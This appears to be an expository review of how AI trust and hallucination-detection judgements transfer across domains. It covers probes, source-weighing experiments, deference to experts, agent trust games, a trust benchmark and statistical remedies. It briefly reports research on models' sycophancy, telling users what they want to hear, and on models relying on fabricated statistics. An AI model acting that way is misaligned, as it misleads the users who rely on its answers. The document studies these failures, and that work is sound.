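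In the study by Kamath and colleagues, passage length was an important input to the correctness model. Removing it reduced the share of questions the system could answer at 80% accuracy from 56.1% to 51.7%. Longer passages contain more possible answers, which is a good reason for lower confidence. But passage length also differs greatly between datasets, so the model could have used it to identify unfamiliar ones. If so, it would underestimate the system's accuracy on a new dataset with long passages and easy questions.

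Surface features such as phrasing can still be useful cues, at least for models whose phrasing the detector has learned. Xiao and colleagues found that their correctness models were more accurate when they were given the full response than when they were given only the chosen answer. The arithmetic probes also kept working when the sums appeared within chains of reasoning, so a change of format alone does not necessarily make a detector fail.

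### Different kinds of error

Transfer may also be poor because models make several kinds of error, each with its own internal signs. Orgad and colleagues sorted trivia questions by asking each one 30 times. For some, the model gave more than ten different answers, and for others, it gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. Probes on Mistral-7B-Instruct identified the first kind with an AUROC of 0.84 and the second with only 0.67. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) calls the repeated errors "stubborn hallucinations" and notes that detectors based on agreement between answers miss them.

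A model can also answer wrongly when it has the relevant facts. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asked models to choose between two candidates, and separately asked about the fact that ruled one out and the fact that fitted the other. One version of Claude got both facts right for 76% of the questions but still chose the wrong candidate on 19% of those. These cases made up 61% of its errors. A detector that looks for missing knowledge would be unlikely to catch them.

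A detector could fail in a new domain because the mix of errors is different, even if each kind of error looks the same everywhere. Suppose a detector catches 90% of guesses and 20% of stubborn errors. It would catch 76% of all errors (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2) in a domain where 80% are guesses and the rest are stubborn, but 34% in a domain where only 20% are guesses.

*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* takes its detectors' low scores on new domains as evidence that models produce hallucinations through different pathways in different domains. The scores could also be lower because the mix of errors differs between domains. A researcher could separate the two explanations by training a detector on one kind of error, such as guesses, and testing it on the same kind in another domain.

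Something similar may happen with different kinds of falsehood. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B. Each had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own dataset, and the probes for five types of truth transferred well to one another's datasets. But they failed to detect sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on a dataset that reverses the usual expectations about lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five types of truth, which is worse than chance.

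Probes transferred better between sycophancy and the five types of truth in versions of the model that had not been trained as chatbots. The paper concludes that chatbot training makes the model represent sycophancy less like other falsehoods. If so, a probe may need retesting whenever the answering model is retrained, even if the questions stay the same.

### How much varied training helps

Training on several subjects should make a detector less likely to rely on cues that work in only one. *The Confidence Manifold* checked this by training probes on three datasets and testing them on a fourth. The table compares their average AUROC on new datasets with that of probes trained only on TruthfulQA.

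| Answering model | Trained on TruthfulQA only | Trained on three datasets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.500 | 0.503 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.509 | 0.561 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.621 | 0.729 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.660 | 0.905 |

Varied training helped greatly with Qwen2-7B and hardly at all with GPT-2, although probes trained separately on each dataset found a usable signal in every model. It therefore seems to help only when the answering model's internal signals for different subjects have something in common. TruthfulQA is an unusual dataset to train on alone because it concentrates on misconceptions, so part of the gain may come from adding more typical questions.

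*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* likewise found that a probe trained on all its datasets together did well on every one of them, including sycophancy. One set of weights can therefore work for all of those datasets. But every test dataset was also represented in training, so we can't conclude that the probe would work on a kind of falsehood it had never seen.

The GSM8K result from Kadavath and colleagues is a better test. Adding three tasks to the trivia training data raised AUROC on this unfamiliar task from 0.624 to 0.752. However, one of the added tasks was arithmetic, so the gain may have come from training on something similar to school mathematics rather than from variety. Calibration on GSM8K also improved, but the model went from being mostly underconfident to being overconfident.

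Steyvers and colleagues compared training on one dataset with training on three, using the task in which the model chooses between two questions. Training on one dataset brought little or no improvement on the others, and sometimes made performance worse. Training on three improved AUROC on new datasets by about 0.05 when they scored the choices by which question the model answered correctly.

The choice of training data can matter more than the number of datasets. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) found that training a model's confidence on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, improved it on medical cases, but training on medical cases did not help with HotpotQA. In *Beyond In-Domain Detection* (2026), detectors trained on CoQA, a set of conversations with follow-up questions, often transferred relatively well. The paper suggests that conversations provide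 more varied contexts, but does not test this.

Kamath and colleagues come closest to separating the effect of variety from that of quantity, because they kept the number of training examples for their correctness model fixed. Replacing half of the SQuAD examples with examples from another dataset raised the share of questions the system could answer from 53.7% to 56.1%, still far below the 74.9% possible with perfect knowledge of which answers were right. The gain was larger when the added dataset resembled the test dataset. For example, TriviaQA and SearchQA both use text from web pages, and adding either one improved results on the other. None of the other datasets improved results much on HotpotQA.

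## How language models judge sources and partners in unfamiliar settings

An error detector learns from thousands of marked answers. A general-purpose language model usually has no such training, but people ask it to reconcile conflicting reports, and software agents built on it must decide whether to check each other's work. Because its training text covers almost every subject, the model might judge trustworthiness equally well in all of them. It might also rely on the same misleading cue in all of them, or treat success in one domain as evidence about an unrelated one.

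### Impossible statistics in three professions

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested whether language models discount a source whose numbers cannot be right. They wrote workplace chats in which four sources disagree about a figure and someone asks an AI assistant for its best estimate. The figure was the share of customers a company keeps (venture capital), the return on an advertising campaign (marketing) or the share of people with an infection (public health). They tested Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 32B, OLMo 3.1 32B Think and GPT-5.4.

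One of the four sources is an analyst, and the researchers varied how the analyst presents the estimate. In venture capital, the versions were:

- **Bare claim:** a model of customer losses gives 75% retention.
- **Sound method:** the analyst adds that the model used 18 months of data on 2,400 accounts.
- **Sound method with valid statistics:** the analyst also gives a 95% confidence interval of 72% to 78%.
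- **Sound method with impossible statistics:** the interval is now 74.97% to 75.03%.
- **Unsuitable method:** the analyst describes a technique that doesn't fit the task, either with or without statistics.

With 2,400 accounts, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25/2,400) = 0.0088, so the interval should run from about 73.3% to 76.7%. An interval as narrow as the analyst's would require about 8 million accounts. The marketing analyst reports a p-value of 0.00003 from an experiment on 14 regions. There are only 3,432 ways to divide 14 regions into two groups of seven, so a test that compares the actual division with all the others cannot give a p-value below 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. The public health analyst reports a correlation of 0.97 between measurements too noisy to correlate above about 0.75.

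Pradhan and Goley measured reliance on the analyst as the distance from the other sources' average to the model's estimate, divided by the distance from that average to the analyst's figure. If the others average 82% and the analyst says 49%, an estimate of 55% scores (55 − 82)/(49 − 82) = 0.82. A score of 0 means the model ignored the analyst.

When the analyst disagreed with all three other sources, a sound method with valid statistics raised the score by 0.445 over a bare claim, while an unsuitable method raised it very little. Neither a hint that a source had a conflict of interest nor a sign of the boss's seniority made much difference. Adding impossible statistics to a sound method had about 74% of the effect of adding valid ones.

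This 74% is an average over three domains that differed considerably. Pradhan and Goley also calculated the analyst's share of all four sources' influence on the estimate, where 25% would mean equal weight. Averaged over the six models, the shares were:

| Analyst's presentation | Venture capital | Marketing | Public health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare claim | 23% | 39% | 37% |
| Sound method, no statistics | 42% | 64% | 65% |
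| Sound method, valid statistics | 60% | 77% | 74% |
| Sound method, impossible statistics | 47% | 79% | 79% |
| Unsuitable method, with statistics | 31% | 41% | 50% |

In marketing and public health, impossible statistics gave the analyst slightly more influence than valid ones. In venture capital, impossible statistics added 5 points to the analyst's influence and valid ones added 18. For Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4, impossible ones added at most one point in that domain. When the researchers asked which source was most credible, Opus 4.5 chose the venture-capital analyst 98% of the time with valid statistics and 52% of the time with impossible ones. In the other two domains, it chose the analyst at least 98% of the time with either kind.

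The blind spot therefore appeared in all three domains but was much weaker in one. This may be due to the type of error rather than the subject, because each domain had a different type and the venture-capital error was the easiest to spot. When the models reviewed the analyst's claim on its own, they all found the venture-capital error at least 95% of the time. Five found the public-health error in 75% to 97% of reviews, while GPT-5.4 found it in 20%. No model found the marketing error in more than 23%.

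Pradhan and Goley conclude that models can detect fabricated statistics but don't use this ability when they combine sources. That fits the results for venture capital and, for most models, public health. In marketing, the models mostly failed to detect the error, which is understandable because the analyst never says which test produced the p-value.

Models did not always trust a source less after detecting an error. Sonnet 4.5 questioned the statistic in its written reasoning in 29% of the venture-capital chats with impossible numbers, but still endorsed the analyst in about half of those chats.

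Giving Opus 4.5 a checklist of the exact statistical checks to make lowered its reliance on the analyst by 0.39 when the statistics were impossible, but also by 0.18 when they were valid. GPT-5.4's reliance fell by 0.22 with impossible statistics and only 0.04 with valid ones, so the researchers' description of the effect of such prompts as blanket scepticism is too strong for that model. However, the checklist named the kinds of error the researchers had planted, which an ordinary user wouldn't know to list.

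### A habit can transfer and be wrong everywhere

Pradhan and Goley studied what the models represent internally by training probes on the activations of Qwen and OLMo in one domain and testing them in another. Probes that separated sound methods from unsuitable ones transferred well, with average AUROCs of 0.83 for Qwen and 0.92 for OLMo. Probes that separated valid statistics from impossible ones scored 0.52 and 0.56, close to chance. In both models, then, the representation of whether a passage reads like competent analysis is much the same in all three domains, but it does not indicate whether the numbers are possible.

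A researcher who looked only for a drop in performance between domains would miss judgements that were already poor in the first domain. Suppose a model gives every source with a sound-looking method a 0.9 probability of having valid numbers, when only half of them do. In venture capital, its AUROC for validity is 0.5, because all the sources get the same score, and its probabilities are 40 percentage points too high. Both figures are the same in marketing and public health, so the researcher would find no drop.

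Pradhan and Goley suggest that models acquire this habit because the statistics in published text are almost always consistent, so training does little to reward checking them. They did not test this explanation directly, but they examined OLMo at four stages of its later training. The difference in reliance between sound and unsuitable methods grew from 0.44 to 0.61, while the difference between valid and impossible statistics grew only from 0.02 to 0.06.

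When the models saw only the analyst's claim, probes could separate valid from impossible statistics across domains, but sometimes with the two classes reversed. Probes trained on public health had an AUROC of 0 on the other two domains, a complete reversal, possibly because the impossible number in public health is too large, while those in the other domains are too small. The researchers counted such reversals as successful separation, as Orgad and colleagues did with error detectors, but a user without labels from the new domain could not correct for them.

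### Experts on facts and on morals

Models also respond to labels that identify who gave an answer. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) tested Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1 on 300 yes-or-no questions from each of three datasets. BoolQ tests reading comprehension, StrategyQA tests multi-step factual reasoning, and ETHICS tests moral judgement.

In each prompt, the researchers told the model that one, three, five or nine advisers had given the same answer. The advisers were either all friends, all domain experts or all other language models. The researchers chose that answer at random, so it was right about half the time. The table shows how often the models agreed with nine advisers who were wrong. The odds ratio is the odds of agreeing with wrong experts divided by the odds of agreeing with wrong language models.

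| Dataset | Nine experts | Nine language models | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 36.5% | 16.0% | 20.5 points | 3.0 |
| StrategyQA | 39.0% | 15.5% | 23.5 points | 3.5 |
| ETHICS | 63.9% | 38.7% | 25.2 points | 2.8 |

The models gave the experts' wrong answer much more often on moral questions than on factual ones, but they also agreed more often with other language models' wrong answers there. Some of this agreement reflects mistakes the models would have made anyway, rather than deference. Without advice, their accuracy was 62% to 87% on ETHICS and 88% to 96% on the factual datasets. The extra effect of the word "experts" was about the same for moral and factual questions. It was slightly larger on moral questions in percentage points, but slightly smaller than on StrategyQA or BoolQ in odds.

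It's hard to say whether that stability is justified. An expert would obviously be more reliable than a language model on whether a bank was nationalised, but it's much less clear what makes someone an expert on a moral question. However, the models had no information showing that the experts were right only half the time. If nine real experts independently agreed, they would usually be right, and deferring to them would be sensible. The experiment measures how strongly the models defer to experts under conditions that make deference look bad.

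In a second experiment, the models received opposite answers from one person and one language model. When the person was an expert, the models changed the answer they had given without advice on only about 7% of factual questions and 13% of moral ones. When they did change it, they moved towards the expert 91% of the time on BoolQ, 95% on StrategyQA and 81% on ETHICS. When the person was a friend, they moved towards the friend only 28% to 40% of the time.

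### Whether the expertise has to fit the subject

In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave 11 models multiple-choice questions on algebra, law and medicine, adding a line that attributed an answer to an adviser of one of four ranks. In medicine, the ranks ran from first-year medical student to board-certified physician. The models generally deferred more to higher-ranked advisers in all three subjects. On one set of medical questions, a wrong answer lowered the accuracy of a small DeepSeek-R1 model by 2 percentage points when it was attributed to a first-year student and by 36 when it was attributed to a physician.

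Advice changed the models' answers most often in algebra, which surprised the researchers because algebra is the most objective of the three subjects. This may be because the algebra questions were hard for the models, which had to choose an option without writing out any working. Without advice they got only 18% to 36% of these questions right, and a model that is close to guessing has good reason to take advice.

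Mammen and colleagues show that models respond to an adviser's rank, but they do not show whether a model would trust a physician less on algebra than on medicine. This is because every adviser in law and medicine had training in the subject of the question, and the example prompt for algebra calls the adviser a "Professor" without naming a field.

In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) took three small models' average activations for sentences typical of experts, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years," and subtracted their average activations for sentences typical of novices. The result is a direction in each model's activations, and a prompt's position along it is an expertise score. They then asked the models 100 questions from each of 20 professions, adding a line stating the user's profession. For nearly all the professions, the score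 was higher when the user's profession fitted the question than when it was in an unrelated field.

Moving Llama-3-8B's activations along this direction towards the novice end also lowered the share of job applicants it recommended hiring from 95% to 41%, although the researchers had derived the direction from sentences unrelated to hiring. These small models therefore seem to register whether expertise fits a subject. However, the score might partly reflect a simpler match between topics, since the word "nurse" and a question about nursing share one. The study did not test whether the models were more likely to believe a claim from someone in the relevant profession.

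### Judging people's character in different roles

A mismatch of subject mainly concerns competence, but Lerman and Dover (2025), in *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, also studied benevolence and integrity. They described people who were high or low in each of the three traits and varied their age, gender and religion. Five models and 1,000 human participants then rated a manager or decided how much to lend a business owner, how much to donate to someone founding a charity, how many days to travel with a guide, or how many hours to leave children with a babysitter. The table gives the correlation between each perceived trait and trust for GPT-5 and for people.

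| Scenario | Competence: GPT-5 | Competence: people | Benevolence: GPT-5 | Benevolence: people | Integrity: GPT-5 | Integrity: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Loan | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Donation | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.21 | −0.05 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Travel guide | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Babysitter | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.43 |

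GPT-5 weighed traits differently depending on the scenario. Benevolence was closely related to babysitting hours and hardly related to the size of a loan, which seems reasonable, since a kind person is not necessarily more likely to repay. But the scenarios had no outcomes, so they can't show whether the importance that GPT-5, or people, gave each trait would have led to good decisions.

Bias also varied with the scenario. Most models showed little evidence of bias when rating managers. In the loan scenario, most models recommended about $5,000 more for men than for women, and being Jewish raised the recommended loan by $2,000 to $14,000, depending on the model. An auditor who tested the models only on managers would have missed these differences. The contrast may be partly due to measurement, because the manager scenario used a trust questionnaire and the loan scenario used dollar amounts.

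*Can LLMs Reason About Trust?* (Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues, 2025), a pilot study, examined how models explain trust between two other people. Four models read a series of conversations between a professor and a prospective PhD student. After the student missed a second deadline without asking for help, GPT-4o described the professor's trust in the student's competence as fragile, but still found willingness and a sense of safety on both sides. This distinction between competence and willingness is plausible. However, in its analysis of the first conversation, GPT-4o credited the professor with advice he had not given. The study covered only one relationship, so it cannot show whether the reasoning would be sound in another setting.

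### One partner's failure and the rest of the team

When software agents work together, one agent's failure may change how much the others trust the rest of the team. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) studied this in a game where four agents need a four-part password to escape. Each agent knows one part and can pay a coin to check another. Submitting a wrong password is fatal, but if nobody submits any password, a randomly chosen agent dies. Three agents ran on the model being tested, and the fourth followed a script that determined when it was wrong.

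Chen compared each model with a version of itself that remembered nothing from earlier games. When a fourth agent was always right, memory reduced Claude Opus 4.6's checks from 4.9 to 1.3 per game, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's only from 6.2 to 5.7. Among the models that responded when the fourth agent failed in the first game, GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its later checks at that agent, compared with 7% without memory, while Opus 4.6 kept its checks spread across the team, at 2.1 per game.

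Chen says both Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 respond to a failure by checking the whole team again. Sonnet's results after a single early failure don't support this, because it made 2.2 checks per game whether or not the failure had occurred. Two failures in the middle of the series did raise its checks to 2.9 per game, and it aimed more of them at the agent that had failed.

Wider checking is not necessarily a mistake, because the agents never saw directly who had given a wrong answer. They had to infer it from a conflict over one part of the password or from the death of an agent that submitted a wrong password, which could have been wrong in any part. All the evidence came from one kind of game, so it concerns how distrust spreads between partners, not between tasks.

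### A benchmark with a known best answer

It's often hard to tell whether a model has trusted a partner too much. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) makes this measurable by stating all the relevant probabilities and costs in the prompt. Its benchmark has 324 scenarios in 23 categories, such as resolving conflicting advice and allocating tasks. In each scenario, a model makes three decisions about an imperfect partner, such as whether to delegate a job, check the work or take over. Chu and Huang found the exact best policy by calculating the expected cost of every possible last action, then using the lowest to calculate the expected cost of each earlier action.

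In one scenario, a model has to get a small job done in domain X, then a job in domain Y, then a large job in X. It can delegate each job to a partner for free or pay for a backup that never fails. The partner has an independent 70% chance of being good in each domain and is otherwise weak. A good partner succeeds 90% of the time and a weak one 30%. Failures cost 4, 8 and 12 on the three jobs, and the backups cost 1.8, 2.6 and 3.5. After the first job, a software change affects only X. It has a 40% chance of randomly reassigning the partner as good or weak in X, with equal probability.

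Suppose the model delegates the first job and the partner succeeds. The best choice for the last job then follows in four steps:

1. The overall chance of success was 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72, so the probability that the partner was good at X rises to 0.63/0.72 = 0.875.
2. The software change brings it down to 0.6 × 0.875 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.725.
3. The chance of success at the last job is 0.725 × 0.9 + 0.275 × 0.3 = 0.735.
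4. Delegating has an expected cost of 12 × 0.265 = 3.18, which is less than the 3.5 for the backup.

If the partner had failed at the first job, the chance of success at the last one would be 0.51. Delegating would then cost 5.88 on average, and the backup would be better. The calculation leaves out the result of the Y job because it is not evidence about X. The margin is so narrow that a model would pay for a backup it didn't need if it lowered its estimate for X from 0.735 to 0.70 because of a failure at Y.

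Chu and Huang tested for this mistake. They gave each model two histories in which the partner had succeeded at the first X job. The histories differed only in whether the partner then succeeded or failed at Y, and the right decision in both was to delegate the last job. This was one of 36 pairs of histories. The right decision was the same for both histories in five pairs and different in the other 31. The last two columns of the table show how many pairs a model got right on both decisions.

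| Model | Scenarios with all three decisions right | Different decisions needed (of 31) | Same decision needed (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 31 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 30 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 29 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 24 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 26 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 26 | 4 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 25 | 4 |

At least five of the seven models handled the scheduling pair correctly. The other two, Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.8, each missed one of the five pairs that called for the same decision, but the paper does not identify which. Each model answered each history only once, and a model that always delegated would also have passed the scheduling pair.

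In another scenario, the model learns about a partner from either a selected demonstration or a randomly chosen practice example. Suppose again that a partner has a 70% chance of being good, and that good and weak partners succeed 90% and 30% of the time. One success at a random attempt raises the probability that the partner is good to 0.875. If the partner instead makes five attempts and shows only its best, a weak partner can show a success 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵) and a good one almost always can, so the demonstration raises the probability only to about 0.74.

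Chu and Huang list the transfer of demonstrated performance among the cases where at least one model changed its decision between the two histories, as it should have, but did not choose the best action in both. They give no separate score for this scenario.

Many other errors were of this kind. In 74 scenarios, a model could pay to test one of two partners before one of them might be replaced. Testing was a waste of money in 32 of these scenarios, yet the seven models bought 108 tests in them. All but one were tests of the partner who was certain to stay. This suggests that the models considered which evidence would still apply later but misjudged its value. Of the 108 tests, 61 could not have reduced later costs.

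### When the prompt does not say how domains are related

High scores on this benchmark don't show that a model can tell for itself when evidence transfers. The scheduling prompt states that the partner's abilities in X and Y are independent and that the software change affects only X, so a model that reads the prompt correctly and does the arithmetic will ignore the result from Y. LLM4Trust also fixed its answer in advance by treating trust in a new context as zero.

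A different relation between the domains can reverse the right decision. Suppose that 80% of partners who are good at Y are also good at X, compared with 47% of those who are weak at Y. The overall share who are good at X is still 70%, and the correlation between the two abilities is about one third. If the model observes the same two results as before, a success at the first X job and a failure at Y, the probability that the partner is good at X at the last job is 0.67 instead of 0.725. Delegating would cost 3.57 on average, so the backup is the better choice.

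Outside a benchmark, an agent that has seen a partner ruin a spreadsheet may have to decide whether to let it draft a contract. No one tells the agent how closely the two skills are correlated or whether the partner's software has changed since, so it has to estimate both from what it knows about similar partners. A benchmark could test this by replacing the statement that the domains are independent with records of many earlier partners' results in both domains. Some sets of records would show a correlation and others would not.

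## How to test and correct a trust judgement before reusing it

Someone with records from several domains can test how well a judgement transfers before relying on it in a new one. Developers commonly shuffle all their labelled cases, train on 80% of them and test on the rest. This test is too easy because both sets contain cases from every domain, so a cue that works in only one domain still looks useful.

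Cases can also be related in ways that a random split ignores. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) found that language models tie particular phrases to particular people. In the paper's example, a model had to name a musician who recorded for Warner Bros. but had no link to an act called the All-Stars. It chose Eric Clapton over the correct answer, Rod Stewart, possibly because it associates the label more strongly with Clapton. An error detector trained on some questions about Clapton and tested on others might do well just by learning about Clapton.

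### Holding out whole domains

Leave-one-domain-out testing avoids both problems:

1. Group the records by whatever will differ in the new setting, such as the marketplace, the school or the subject.
2. Set one whole group aside.
3. Use only the other groups to train the judgement and to choose its features, settings and cutoffs.
4. Measure ranking and calibration on the group set aside.
5. Repeat for every group, and report the worst result as well as the average.

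A classifier can do much worse when whole datasets are held out than when the data is split at random. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested classifiers that detect malicious prompts, a task related to judging whether a message is safe to act on. One classifier's AUROC was 0.996 with random splits and 0.912 with whole datasets held out, which means the share of pairs of malicious and harmless prompts it ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across the four main models, the gap in AUROC ranged from 8 to 16.5 points. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that every detector it tested did no better than chance on unfamiliar data.

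A random split is still the right test for a judgement that will be used on the same mix of cases as in training. The split should depend on the purpose of the test, as the review *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) argues. The name of a test can also be misleading. In *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, "leave-one-out" means training on one dataset and testing on the other five, which is harder than training on five and testing on the sixth.

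Results from held-out domains predict how a judgement will do in a new domain only if the new domain differs from the old ones about as much as they differ from each other. When Soh and colleagues held out one robot task at a time, the remaining tasks closely resembled it. Having few domains also limits the conclusion, even if each contains many cases. If a judgement passes in all six held-out domains, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 7/8 that it will pass in a seventh domain of the same sort.

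### Three comparisons

A reused trust judgement's score in a new domain means little without a baseline. A trustor should compare the reused judgement with one learned only from new-domain data, and with a guess that gives every case the same probability. Negative transfer has occurred if the reused judgement does worse than the one learned only from new data. *Deep transfer learning for image classification* (2022) measures negative transfer as the error with the old data minus the error without it.

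The three marketplaces from earlier show why both comparisons matter. On each, 32% of sellers have a long history. Suppose the assistant either keeps its old probabilities (0.90 for a long history and 0.37 for a short one) or learns new ones from 20 orders, six of them from sellers with long histories. It calculates the new probabilities by applying Laplace's rule to each group of sellers, and the constant guess by applying the rule to all 20 orders. The table gives the expected Brier scores, where lower is better.

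| Judgement | New base rate only | Covariate shift only | Cue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reused without correction | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Learned from 20 new orders | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Constant guess from the same orders | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.22 |

Under covariate shift, the old judgement does better than one the assistant can learn from 20 orders. When only the base rate has changed, the old judgement still ranks sellers as well as before but scores worse than a constant guess. The base-rate correction would lower its score from 0.23 to 0.12 (lower is better), which is also better than learning afresh. But where the cue has reversed, the same correction would raise the score from 0.39 to 0.58.

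The constant guess also exposes scores that mostly reflect the base rate, like those in *HalluScan*.

Whether transfer is negative depends on how much new data there is. With thousands of new orders, the assistant would do at least as well in all three marketplaces by learning from those orders alone, apart from tiny errors. With no labelled new data, transfer can do worse than a random guess. Where the cue has reversed, an assistant that trusts only sellers with long histories is wrong about 74% of sellers, while a coin toss would be wrong about 50%. *Deep transfer learning for image classification* is therefore too optimistic when it claims that negative transfer would not happen without labelled new data because even a bad method would beat a random guess.

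One remedy is to discard old data that has little to do with the new domain. Wang, Dai and colleagues built a filter that does this (*Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, 2018), and it improved all six transfer methods they tried it with.

### Discounting old evidence

A trustor can also keep the old evidence but give it less weight. Suppose a trustee succeeded 90 times in 100 in the old domain and 4 times in 10 in the new one. Medical statisticians face the same problem when they combine an earlier trial with a current one, and a common solution is the power prior of Ibrahim and Chen. It multiplies the old counts by a weight *a* between 0 and 1. With a uniform Beta prior, which treats all success rates as equally likely at the start, the formula in *A Bayesian Bootstrap Approach for Dynamic Borrowing for Minimizing Mean Squared Error* (2024) gives an average estimate of

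trust = (1 + 90*a* + 4)/(2 + 100*a* + 10)

- Full transfer (*a* = 1): 95/112 = 0.85.
- Old evidence counted at one tenth (*a* = 0.1): 14/22 = 0.64.
- No transfer (*a* = 0): 5/12 = 0.42.

If the true success rate in the new domain is 0.4, the old record delays the correction. After *n* new trials, of which 0.4*n* succeed on average, the expected estimate with full transfer is (91 + 0.4*n*)/(102 + *n*), which falls to 0.5 after 400 trials. With the discount, the expected estimate is (10 + 0.4*n*)/(12 + *n*), which falls to 0.5 after 40 trials.

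Now suppose the two domains agree and the true rate is 0.9 in both. With full transfer, someone who needs an estimate of at least 0.88 before relying on the trustee can do so at once, because their estimate is already 91/102, or about 0.89. The discount discards some of this good evidence, so they need 28 new trials on average, compared with 38 if they start afresh.

The next table compares the typical error of each estimate after ten new trials. (It is the root mean square error, allowing for chance in both records, with a true old rate of 0.9.)

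| True rate in the new domain | Full transfer | One tenth | No transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

The discount is a compromise that is neither the best nor the worst of the three in either row. *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026) also concludes that fully compatible old data should count in full.

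To help choose the weight, the trustor can calculate how probable the new results would be under each weight and favour the weights that make them most probable. Four successes in ten are about 190 times as probable with no transfer as with full transfer. Nine successes in ten would have been only about four times as probable with full transfer as with none. Ten trials can therefore reveal a large difference between domains, but they provide only weak evidence that the domains agree.

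A method in *Eliciting prior information from clinical trials via calibrated Bayes factor* (2024) adjusts the weight in this way. In simulations with success-or-failure data, the method started from an average weight of 0.92 when the old and new records agreed almost perfectly, and from 0.08 when they disagreed strongly.

### Learning the discount from several domains

A trustor with records from several domains can also learn the discount from how much those domains differ. Statisticians do this with a hierarchical model, which treats the success rate in each domain as a draw from a common distribution. If that distribution is a Beta distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation *v*, and the trustee succeeds *s* times in *n* trials in the new domain, then

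trust = (*km* + *s*)/(*k* + *n*), where *k* = *m*(1 − *m*)/*v*² − 1

Here *k* is the number of new trials that would carry the same weight as the experience from other domains. Suppose the average success rate across domains is 0.7. If rates vary little between domains, with a standard deviation of 0.05, *k* is 83, and 4 successes in 10 new trials lower trust only to 0.67. If the standard deviation is 0.2, *k* is about 4, and the same results lower trust to 0.49. This method is partial pooling with a weight estimated from data. The earlier formula for stereotypes has the same form but fixes *k* at 2.

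Estimating how much domains differ requires data from several of them. Ten thousand orders from one marketplace give no information about how much marketplaces differ, and data from three marketplaces give very little. The estimate applies to a new domain only if that domain resembles a draw from the same distribution. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) partially pools a language model's success rates across subdomains within each domain, but treats the domains themselves as independent. The power prior can also give each earlier source its own weight, as *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (2026) describes, so that one misleading source need not reduce the weight of the others.

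Error detectors can borrow selectively in a similar way. In *Adaptive Transfer of Representational Signatures for LLM Reliability Detection*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) train one probe on each of five old datasets and a sixth on a few labelled questions from the new dataset. The final score is a weighted average of the six probes' scores. To set the weights, they divide the new questions into three parts and score each part with a version of the new probe trained on the other two. Otherwise the new probe would be judged on its own training questions and look better than it is.

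They tested this with each of six datasets in turn as the new domain, averaging over five language models:

| Labelled questions in the new domain | AUROC, new data only | AUROC, with old domains added |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.742 | 0.810 |
| 50 | 0.773 | 0.817 |

With 25 questions, adding the old domains helped on every dataset and with every model, and most of the weight went to the old probes. The gain shrank as more labels became available. With all the available labels on TriviaQA, AUROC was 0.860 without the old domains and 0.861 with them.

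Two details make the result less striking. The 25 questions supplied 375 labelled answers, because each question came in three wordings with five answers per wording. The average gain also fell from 6.8 points to 1.6 when Li and colleagues replaced their probes with a detector based on attention patterns. They measured ranking and classification but did not test whether the resulting probabilities were accurate.

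### What 50 labelled cases can show

Most of these methods need labelled cases from the new domain. The trustor should draw them at random, including cases the old judgement would reject, because the outcomes of those cases would otherwise stay unknown.

Suppose a trust judgement is right in 40 of 50 test cases, or 80%. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/50) = 0.057, so the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × 0.057, or about 11 points. The true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 91%. This is enough to rule out the 50% accuracy expected from guessing, but not to distinguish 80% from 75%. Reducing the margin to three points would take about 680 cases.

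*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against this simple formula when there are fewer than a few hundred cases. The Bayesian alternative it suggests, with a uniform prior, gives about 67% to 89% here, which is close to the simple formula's range. The two methods differ more when the success rate is near 0% or 100%. For ten successes in ten trials, the simple formula gives a margin of error of zero, while the Bayesian interval starts at about 72%.

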